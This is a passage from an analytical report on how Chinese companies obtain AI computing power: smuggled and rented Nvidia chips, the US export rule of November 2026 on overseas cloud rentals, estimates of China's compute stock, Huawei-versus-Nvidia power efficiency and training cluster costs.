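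Enforcement has been slow. According to Epoch AI, BIS stopped Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary long before prosecutors published the indictment, so other undisclosed investigations may be under way. Transit countries have begun to help. Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for high-performance US AI chips that enter or leave the country, according to Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. In November 2026, its trade minister said that data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

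### From scattered chips to a training cluster

Developers could build four clusters like the one in the Grok 4 example from 660,000 H100e, but only if a few of them owned the chips, kept them in a few places and connected them with fast networks. Most of the sales that reporters have documented are far too small for that. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s would take 20 years to complete the Grok 4 run.

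The Supermicro hardware alone comes to 141,000 H100e, nearly the 146,000 of the Grok 4 example, so a developer that received all of it could have built a cluster at the 2025 frontier. However, prosecutors say the chips went to China through a network of brokers, and nobody has shown publicly where most of them ended up. The largest sale by an individual broker in Epoch's list is 4,800 chips. That is enough to run experiments, adapt existing models or serve users, but repeating the Grok 4 run on them would take eight years.

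Repairs are a further difficulty. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and considers it an open question how well other engineers can do the work. A calculation with invented numbers shows why their skill matters. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips in servers of eight, and one chip in twenty fails during a year. By the end of the year, about a third of the servers contain at least one dead chip:

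1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Training software usually needs all eight chips in a server, so without repairs the developer would lose a third of the cluster. If its engineers can use working chips from broken servers to repair others, it would lose only about 5%. The loss would also be smaller in a 100-day run. Lack of service therefore makes a smuggled cluster more expensive but not impossible.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X in November 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad rather than used smuggled ones.

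### Renting chips outside China

A company that rents computing power sends its programs and data to someone else's data centre and gets the results back. The chips don't change owners or cross a border. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they and their foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to buy, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

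In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A red flag requires the supplier to look more closely at the sale but doesn't prohibit it.

The rental business grew quickly in South-East Asia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis called ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, as in an earlier example, three gigawatts could run 1.5 million accelerators, although many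 of these data centres have other customers or do other work.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate starts with clusters built for particular Chinese companies. The largest source of uncertainty among these is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The estimate then adds projects by Tencent and Alibaba in South-East Asia and capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports. A final multiplier allows for undiscovered rentals.

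That multiplier is largely guesswork, because few providers disclose who their customers are. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would answer. Smaller cloud companies are even harder to assess. The Institute for Progress expected rented capacity to make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Singh reports. ChinaTalk's figures already imply a share of more than a third.

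### Does distance rule out training?

Aqib Zakaria, who made the ChinaTalk estimate, doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data between places. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article objects that the delay between China and a foreign data centre does not hinder training, and that rules on exporting Chinese users' data are probably a bigger obstacle.

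The objection is convincing as far as a single site is concerned. The constant traffic between the chips stays inside the cluster. The developer in China only has to send the training data, start the run and collect the results. Suppose the training text has 30 trillion tokens and takes up 4 bytes for each. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, it would arrive in a little over a day:

30 × 10¹² × 4 bytes = 120 terabytes

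120 terabytes ÷ 1.25 gigabytes per second = 96,000 seconds ≈ 27 hours

A finished model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 43 minutes to send back. A few dozen milliseconds of extra delay makes no difference to transfers this long.

If a developer combines distant sites into one cluster, latency leaves chips idle until data arrives from another country. Training methods that exchange data less often can reduce this idle time, but they also change how the model learns. The million H100e therefore can't work as one machine. The size of the training run a Chinese company could carry out abroad depends on the largest site, or group of neighbouring sites, that it can rent.

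Data rules affect some uses of chips rented abroad more than others. A developer can probably send public web text abroad more easily than its Chinese users' conversations, so pre-training should be less of a problem than later training on customer data. Serving people in China from Malaysia would mean sending their questions there, so the rented chips are easier to use for serving customers outside China.

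Some evidence suggests that companies have trained models on rented servers abroad. According to Wong, Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that it was examining media reports of a Chinese company training large language models on Nvidia-equipped servers in the country. Rented clusters have an advantage over smuggled ones because their owners can buy the chips lawfully and get them serviced.

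### The rule of November 2026

BIS's interim final rule restricting such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Federal Register published it. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027 but doesn't delay compliance.

Its central provision applies to data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS decides on applications case by case.

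National Law Review calculates that a data centre exceeds the threshold with 758 H100s, about 0.5% of the cluster in the Grok 4 example. 334 of the newer B200s are enough, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now repealed, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. A Chinese company that stays below the new threshold can still run experiments and adapt small models, but a training run like Grok 4's would take it more than 50 years.

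Splitting a cluster into smaller sites doesn't avoid the threshold, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Sites that trained a single model together would almost certainly meet that definition. It is less clear whether an operator has to add up the capacity it provides to several unrelated Chinese customers.

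The rule also covers indirect customers. A licence may be needed if a data centre rents chips to a company, such as a Singaporean one, that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to it. Suppliers have to find out how a data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre can't or won't tell them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

The rule can also cover chips already abroad, because BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to the companies concerned have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that applying by that date isn't enough. BIS didn't define "significant volume" for this purpose, but it apparently had the 12 million TPP figure in mind.

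A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of their use. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from them. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists another licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

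The main exemption from the rental provision is for commercial recommender systems, which Holland & Knight describes as tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. ByteDance could use the exemption for the chips that select TikTok videos if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. It couldn't also train a chatbot on those chips, because the exemption excludes systems that generate new content.

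### Gaps, legal authority and enforcement

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review explains that its provisions concern exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in Texas has never left the country. Chinese companies can apparently still rent American chips there, although they would depend on providers that the US government can regulate much more easily than those in Johor.

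It is also unclear whether BIS can legally restrict rentals. The agency used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations. WilmerHale adds that BIS urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority to cloud services, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it hasn't become law.

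BIS can clearly attach conditions to the export of a chip, including what the buyer may use it for. Its authority is less clear over a Malaysian operator that bought its chips lawfully years ago and continues to serve a Chinese customer. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that would require such an operator to get a licence.

BIS also claims that some rentals were already illegal. Its 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, and the agency now reads this phrase as covering data centres where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. The reading is hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice on cloud services and with its May 2025 warning, which would have been far too mild if BIS had already considered the practice illegal. A court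 might therefore be reluctant to punish past rentals, but the claim gives operators a reason to end such contracts quickly.

Enforcement will depend on information from thousands of kilometres away. Suppliers have to rely on what data centres tell them about their customers, and a data centre may not know what its customers do for others. BIS can threaten operators with the loss of future chips, and the Commerce Department says it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA. It is unclear how firmly the department will act. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government, and the Commerce Department has faced criticism for not putting Megaspeed on the Entity List.

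The effect on Chinese developers won't be visible before February 2027. They may lose little if BIS grants many licences, as its case-by-case policy allows, but if it grants few, they lose their most lawful route to Nvidia's newest chips.

### Beijing's response

On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with it. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the ministry as accusing the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. The ministry also asked for a return to negotiations.

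President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that week, and China called the talks "positive and constructive". China's strongest retaliation would be to restore its controls on rare earth exports, but that would end the trade truce. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* cites Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thinks Chinese officials would do better to hold back and negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's administration. The truce runs only until January, so the threat of renewed export controls will remain when the first rental licences are due.

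### China's total stock

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies own or can rent a total of 2.8 million H100e of computing power, about 14% of the world's total. The figures are mostly for the end of 2025.

| Channel | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
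| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

The total's range runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so a proper 90% range would be narrower. Using Epoch's median for smuggled chips instead of ChinaTalk's raises the total to about 3 million.

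Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, reached nearly the same number with a different method, estimating how much computing power China would need to train and serve its models. He and Zakaria worked separately and compared results only at the end. Even so, Zakaria says he is confident only to within an order of magnitude. His count doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, and it assumes that Chinese chips meet their stated specifications.

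More than half of the total is American hardware that Chinese companies rented or smugglers brought in. If Chinese companies lost all their rented capacity, they would have 1.8 million H100e left in China. The Huawei chips and licensed H200s of 2026 would add up to another million, much of it better suited to serving models than to training them.

An official Chinese figure allows a rough check. Another reader of the ChinaTalk article points to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The conversion depends on the precision of the arithmetic, which the reader doesn't mention:

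at 16 bits: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 million H100s

at 8 bits: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) ≈ 800,000 H100s

The official figure presumably leaves out chips in other countries, so the comparable ChinaTalk estimate is 1.8 million H100e inside China, or 1.4 million without the smuggled chips. The official figure falls between the two if it was counted in 16-bit arithmetic. If it was counted in 8-bit arithmetic, it is lower than ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese-made chips alone. So either the government used 16-bit arithmetic or ChinaTalk's figure for the mainland is about twice what it should be.

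## Power supply, delivery and efficiency

Chinese developers have to power their chips whether they import them, smuggle them or buy them from Huawei. Huawei's systems do much less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's. China adds generating capacity far faster than the United States, but this alone does not show that cheap electricity can make up for weak chips.

### From chips to megawatts

The power a training site needs is the product of three quantities:

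site power = number of chips × power per chip × cooling overhead

Power per chip includes its share of the power used by servers, network and storage. Cooling overhead is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment, a ratio called power usage effectiveness. This ratio depends partly on climate. According to Nvidia's planning guide for its new Vera Rubin racks, a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year.

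The processors themselves take only about 40% of the power in a frontier data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Each Blackwell chip in a GB200 system draws 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for an H100 (SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*). A 72-chip rack with its networking and storage draws 145 kilowatts, by the figures in Shilov's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. With a cooling overhead of 1.25, an assumed value that also applies to the calculations below, 100,000 chips need:

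100,000 × 2 kW × 1.25 = 250 MW

A site rarely draws its full rated power. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* puts typical use at 50–60% of the rating for cloud computing and above 80% for AI training. Training strains electrical equipment because thousands of chips switch between calculating and exchanging data at the same time. A rack can go from about 30% of its maximum power to 100% and back within milliseconds, according to Nvidia, so engineers have to size components for the peak rather than the average.

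A developer short of power can run each chip below its maximum and install more chips. The planning guide allots a Vera Rubin rack 227 kilowatts at full power, or 3.15 kilowatts per chip. If the whole site needs 1.25 times the power its racks draw, 100 megawatts would support about 25,000 chips at full power. Nvidia advertises 40,000 for a site of that size, with software that caps the chips' power and moves unused power between racks. But according to the guide, training leaves less power to spare than inference does, so 40,000 is probably too high for a training cluster.

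### How much arithmetic a watt provides

The table divides each system's peak speed by its power.

| System | Power (kW) | Basis of the power figure | 16-bit speed per watt | 4-bit speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 559 | Estimate | 0.54 | – |
| Huawei Atlas 950 cabinet (64 × 950DT) | 100 | Huawei's specification | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| Huawei Atlas 650E server (8 × 950DT) | 14.5 | Huawei's stated maximum | 0.23 | 0.86 |
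| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 145 | Estimate | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Nvidia DGX B300 server (8 × B300) | 14.5 | Nvidia's specification | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 | Nvidia's design figure | 1.3 | 11.1 |

*Speeds in trillion operations per second per watt.*

None of these power figures is an independent measurement, and they cover different equipment. The estimates for CloudMatrix and the GB200 rack include networking and storage, while Nvidia (2025) gives about 120 kilowatts for the GB200 rack alone. Huawei's 100 kilowatts covers one cabinet of processors. A complete SuperPoD has 128 of these cabinets plus 32 cabinets of communication equipment, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*, so its true efficiency is somewhat lower than the table indicates.

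The two eight-chip servers offer the most direct comparison, because Huawei and Nvidia each specify 14.5 kilowatts for theirs. For the same power, Nvidia's server does 5.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic and 8.7 times as much 4-bit arithmetic, but has only twice the memory bandwidth.

Shilov calculates that Nvidia's GB200 rack is 2.3 times as efficient as Huawei's CloudMatrix, and Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate 2.5 times in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Real sites give a similar ratio. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts for Huawei's Horinger site, which uses mostly 910Cs. That is about 480 H100e per megawatt. If Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100e. At 946 megawatts, that is about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, or 2.6 times Horinger's figure. The site figures are also estimates, but they don't rest on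 manufacturers' specifications alone.

Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, isn't clearly more power-efficient than the 910C. A 950DT cabinet does less 16-bit arithmetic per watt than CloudMatrix, which uses the 910C, and is more efficient only when a developer can use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Horinger's planned expansion, which includes 75,600 950DTs, would double the site's power to 351 megawatts but raise its computing capacity by only 74%, to 141,000 H100e.

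Huawei's product pages also list lower speeds for the 950DT than the 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second used in most comparisons. The listed speeds work out to 919 trillion per chip in the liquid-cooled cabinet and 804 trillion in the air-cooled server, perhaps because air can't remove enough heat for the chip to run faster. Estimates of Huawei's output that use 0.51 H100e per 950DT may therefore overstate that chip's contribution by 9–24%.

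Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. By the specifications in the table, the gain over the GB200 rack is slight in 16-bit arithmetic and 2.2-fold in 4-bit. Faster memory and links may provide the rest on some workloads, but a developer training in 16 bits shouldn't expect a fivefold gain in efficiency.

### Why Huawei's systems need more power

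Most of the power in a processor goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

switching power ≈ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Smaller transistors use less power because they have less capacitance and can run at a lower voltage. Power scales with the square of voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% reduces power by 19%. Chip foundries claim that each new process node reduces power per transistor by 20–30%, though TechInsights' *It's Getting Hot In Here* cautions that these figures leave out the rising resistance of thinner wires.

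Rubin's 3 nm process is two full generations ahead of the 7 nm class that SMIC uses for Huawei. If each generation cuts power by 20–30%, two generations leave 49–64% of the original power, so Huawei's chips would need 1.6 to 2 times as much power for the same work because of their older process. The Vera Rubin rack does about four times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as the Atlas cabinet, so the design of the chips and the rest of the system would account for at least another factor of two.

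Some of that power goes into the network. Nvidia connects the 72 chips in a GB200 rack with passive copper cables, which need no power. Copper carries such fast signals only a few metres, so Huawei uses optical links to connect chips in different racks. A transceiver at each end converts between electrical signals and light, drawing power continuously. CloudMatrix has 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip, by Patel and colleagues' count. If each drew 6 watts, an assumed figure, they would use 41 kilowatts, about 7% of the system's total. The switches, which fill four of the 16 racks, also draw power. Optics therefore use a noticeable share of the power, but replacing them with copper would not bring Huawei close to Nvidia's efficiency.

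### National supply and local delivery

A country can generate plenty of electricity and still be unable to power a particular data centre. The site needs a grid connection, which requires spare capacity on nearby transmission lines and at a substation. Before the chips can run, the site also needs switchgear, backup supplies, cooling equipment, and transformers to lower the voltage. Any one of these can delay a cluster even if the others are ready.

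China has a large advantage over the US in power generation. Patel and colleagues write that China has added as much capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. China's National Energy Administration counted more than 400 gigawatts of new capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while the US Energy Information Administration counted roughly 50 gigawatts each year. Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which run at full output only part of the time, so growth in electricity use is a better guide to what the system can deliver. China used about 500 terawatt-hours more in 2025 than in 2024, equivalent to 57 gigawatts running continuously.

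American data centres use more electricity than Chinese ones. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 180 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024 and about 100 in China. Data centres therefore used around 4% of the electricity generated in the United States and 1% of that generated in China, so they could grow much more in China before straining the national supply.

The Chinese government also tries to put data centres where electricity is cheap. Its programme "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which began in 2022, directs them towards western and northern provinces with plenty of coal, wind and solar power. Horinger is one of the designated locations. Distance from the coastal cities hardly matters for training, which a developer in China can run even in Malaysia, but it can slow down services that have to respond immediately.

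Subsidies offset part of the cost of running inefficient chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips, after technology companies complained about the higher running costs of Chinese processors. Sites with foreign chips didn't qualify. Halving the price offsets a doubling in electricity use, which nearly covers the estimated difference in efficiency between CloudMatrix and Nvidia's GB200. It covers much less of the fivefold difference between the two eight-chip servers, and it doesn't make more chips available.

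### Why power runs short in the United States

American developers can get far more chips, so they meet the limits of the electricity system sooner. If all of the 5.9 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 drew as much as those in a GB200 rack, they would need:

5.9 million × 2 kW × 1.25 ≈ 15 GW

That is half of the roughly 30 gigawatts that the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Many of these chips, though not all, go to the United States, and developers want to put them in a few very large sites.

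Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks three American sites highest in November 2026 by the power available to their computing equipment. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has about 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene about 824. Although New Carlisle has the most power, Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by computing power. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, and a utility can't simply connect a load that large to the nearest line.

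Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to data centres. Much of the problem is construction time. According to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*, a data centre can be running within a year, but new energy infrastructure for it could take a decade. A developer who orders chips and a grid connection on the same day may therefore get the chips years before the power.

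Grid operators also have reason to be careful, because a large data centre can disrupt the power supply to other customers. 404 Media reports that when a single data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid serving 67 million customers in 13 states, lights flickered from Washington to Chicago. Training runs can also disturb the grid, because their power demand may rise or fall by hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

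Many developers therefore plan to generate their own power. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) draws on more than 350 projects of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. North America accounted for 80% of the power planned in the 2025 proposals. The largest projects are campuses of several gigawatts designed to run entirely off the grid, while others would combine a grid connection with smaller generators on site. Gas turbines are a common choice because they can run at any hour. Developers that use them avoid the queue for a grid connection but have to wait for turbines, permits and often a gas pipeline. Many of these projects are only proposals, so their total planned power is a better guide to what developers want than to what they will have.

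### Is the American shortage overstated?

ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) argues that data centres are not among the three most important causes of rising electricity demand worldwide, and that heavy use becomes a policy problem only if it leads to a concrete failure. That is a reasonable answer to fears about global energy use, but it doesn't address the problem facing a developer in Texas or Virginia whose substation has no spare capacity.

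Demand forecasts are also open to doubt. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) reports that Texas expects its yearly electricity demand to more than double between 2025 and 2035, an increase of more than twice California's consumption. US utilities have raised their five-year spending plans by 20% in a year, after almost two decades of nearly flat demand. The article raises doubts about such forecasts. A developer can apply for power in several places and build in only one, so adding up the applications overstates future demand. Speculative applications can still lengthen the queue for everyone else.

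The growth of the largest sites is better evidence that developers can get power when they need it. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. More efficient chips account for part of that growth, but New Carlisle and Colossus 2 still needed about a gigawatt each. Electricity is also a small part of a cluster's total cost, so a developer can pay far more than the normal price to get power a year earlier. Epoch AI questioned the common view of America's "AI power problem" in a December 2025 newsletter.

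The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Power is unlikely to stop the richest American developers from building a frontier cluster, but it affects where they build, how soon they can start using the chips and how much they pay. The shortage will affect smaller developers more because they can't afford their own power stations.

### Trading power for chips

Patel and colleagues argue that China is limited by chips rather than power. They regard CloudMatrix's poor efficiency as a real drawback, but one that China can tolerate. One can test this on the Grok 4 example, which needs 146,000 H100e at 40% utilisation for 100 days. As in the H100e scale, the comparison with the H100 uses 16-bit arithmetic for the two older chips and 8-bit for the two newer ones.

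| Chip | Chips needed | Site power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 58,000 | 145 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 16,500 | 65 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 192,000 | 350 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 286,000 | 560 |

A site with 950DTs would need 560 megawatts, almost nine times as much power as one with Rubins. China could supply that much, and each of the three largest American sites already has more. The chips would be harder to find, since the site would need 286,000, or about 90% of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

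The same holds for Huawei's entire output. The calculation below uses Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million Ascends and assumes that the 950PR, for which no comparable system figure is available, draws as much as the 950DT:

910C: 430,000 × 1.46 kW ≈ 630 MW

950PR and 950DT: 1,070,000 × 1.56 kW ≈ 1,670 MW

with cooling: 2,300 MW × 1.25 ≈ 2.9 GW

Running at full power all year, these chips would use about 25 terawatt-hours, or 5% of the increase in China's electricity use in 2025. Even if each chip used twice the estimated power, running all the chips Huawei makes would take only a tenth of that increase. Individual sites may still have to wait for substations or cooling, but the national electricity supply doesn't limit how many of these chips China can run.

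The claim is partly right, because abundant power lets China use chips that an American developer with a fixed grid connection would reject. At a site with limited power, each old chip uses electricity that a newer one would use more efficiently, so the owner has a reason to replace it early. A Chinese developer with spare power can keep old chips running until they fail. Horinger, for example, still has about 7,700 of the older Ascend 910Bs.

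Operators can also use more power to run an existing chip slightly faster by raising its clock speed, but the voltage usually has to rise too. If both rise by 10%, switching power increases by a factor of 1.1³, or about a third. Heat soon limits further increases, and the lower speed of the 950DT in Huawei's air-cooled server suggests there may be little room to raise the clock speed further.

More electricity helps only if there are more chips to use it, and it doesn't improve SMIC's yield or increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* describes a planned system with 524 exaflops of 8-bit computing power, which would take about 524,000 950DT chips. It would draw around 820 megawatts before cooling, almost exactly as much as Stargate Abilene, and provide the equivalent of 265,000 H100s, less than a quarter of Colossus 2's computing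 power. China could power such a system, but Huawei would need more than a year and a half to make the chips at its forecast rate for 2026.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* extrapolates from current trends that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100e within two years. That run would need about 0.9 gigawatts before cooling with Rubins, but 7.7 gigawatts with 950DTs, several times more than any existing site has. It would also need 4.9 million 950DTs, 15 times the number Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

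Clusters with more chips also have more chip failures, which extra power cannot prevent. If one chip in twenty fails each year, a cluster of 16,500 Rubins loses a chip about every 11 hours, while one of 286,000 950DTs loses one every 37 minutes. Unless the software can replace a failed chip without stopping the run, the larger cluster spends much more of its time restarting, and some of its extra chips only make up for that lost time.

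Power could become a tighter limit in China if the supply of chips grew as fast as optimists expect. In Epoch AI's generous scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in a year. If those chips were no more efficient than the 950DT, they would need 46 to 69 gigawatts, including cooling. That is more than all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025, and about as much as the increase in China's average power consumption that year. Huawei's chips will probably be more efficient by 2030, and China would have to solve its shortages of memory and processor dies before electricity became the limit.

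## Total cost, with one training cluster worked through

Even with Huawei's inefficient chips, a cluster for the Grok 4 run would use less than $100 million of electricity in 100 days, while the chips would cost more than $10 billion. Their price rose sharply in 2026, so a Chinese developer now pays several times as much as an American one for the same run, if it can get the chips.

### What the money buys

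Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $44 billion for each gigawatt its servers can draw. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the other $14 billion pays for the building, land, cooling and electrical equipment. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole site, because some of that power never reaches the servers.

Other estimates vary with chip generation. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) compares the bank Bernstein's figure for GB200 racks with the much higher one Nvidia gives investors, which Bernstein thinks reflects future chips. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a later estimate, between the two, from Foxconn, which assembles the racks.

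| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Share for computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, GB200 | $35 billion | 58% |
| Epoch AI, per gigawatt of server power | $44 billion | 68% |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | up to $47 billion | 69% |
| Nvidia | $50–60 billion | – |

The network between racks is a small part of the cost. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts networking at 3–5% of construction cost. SemiAnalysis adds $800,000 to the $3.1 million price of a GB200 rack, but that figure covers storage and other items as well as networking.

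To compare these one-off costs with running costs, Epoch AI spreads them over the life of the equipment and adds the cost of capital. A one-gigawatt American site with GB200s then costs about $8.5 billion a year. Epoch's inputs also give the electricity bill. The site uses 1.14 times the power that reaches the servers, runs at 71% of its capacity on average and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

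1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

Electricity accounts for 7% of the annual cost, so doubling its price would add only $0.6 billion. How long the hardware lasts matters much more. Replacing it after three years would raise the annual cost to about $13 billion, while a life of seven years would lower it to $7 billion.

The people who run the building cost even less. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes 500 employees at a 400-megawatt site and estimates their cost over three years at $184 million in the United States and $33 million in China. Researchers cost far more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) attributes a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model to research staff, and half to two thirds to accelerators.

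Failures raise the total cost mainly through lost time. In the Beam run described earlier, restarts lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%, so the same work took a sixth more chip time. Replacing failed chips costs less, since a cluster loses about 1.4% of its chips in 100 days if one in twenty fails each year.

A developer also needs computing power for more than the final run. Epoch AI finds that final runs make up less than 25% of research computing costs at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments, failed attempts and models the companies never release. A laboratory with barely enough money for one large run therefore can't pay for the research that makes the run worthwhile.

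### What accelerators cost in 2026

In September 2026 Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT, 20–50% more than two months earlier, depending on the contract. The report, carried by Mint as *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, attributes the increase to the cost of memory. According to *Huawei-Aktie*, Bloomberg's source described a rise of about 60% in three months, which brought the price level with that of an Nvidia B200.

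Older chips became more expensive too. The price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* converts the new prices to about $12,000 and $16,400. Huawei's competitors followed, with Cambricon raising the indicated price of its next chip by 20–30% and MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX making similar increases.

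These are quotes from private negotiations, and large customers may pay less. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, based on orders it had already received. At the September prices, the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI forecasts would bring in about $28 billion. At the prices of early 2026, the 950PRs and 910Cs in that forecast would bring in $12.5 billion, excluding the 950DTs. Huawei therefore probably sold most of the year's chips at the old prices, and the increase will affect new customers most.

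### Performance per dollar

Before the increase, Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. Using 4-bit speeds, it found that a dollar spent on the B300 bought 3.4 times as much arithmetic:

B300: 13,500 trillion ÷ $40,000 ≈ 338 billion operations per second per dollar

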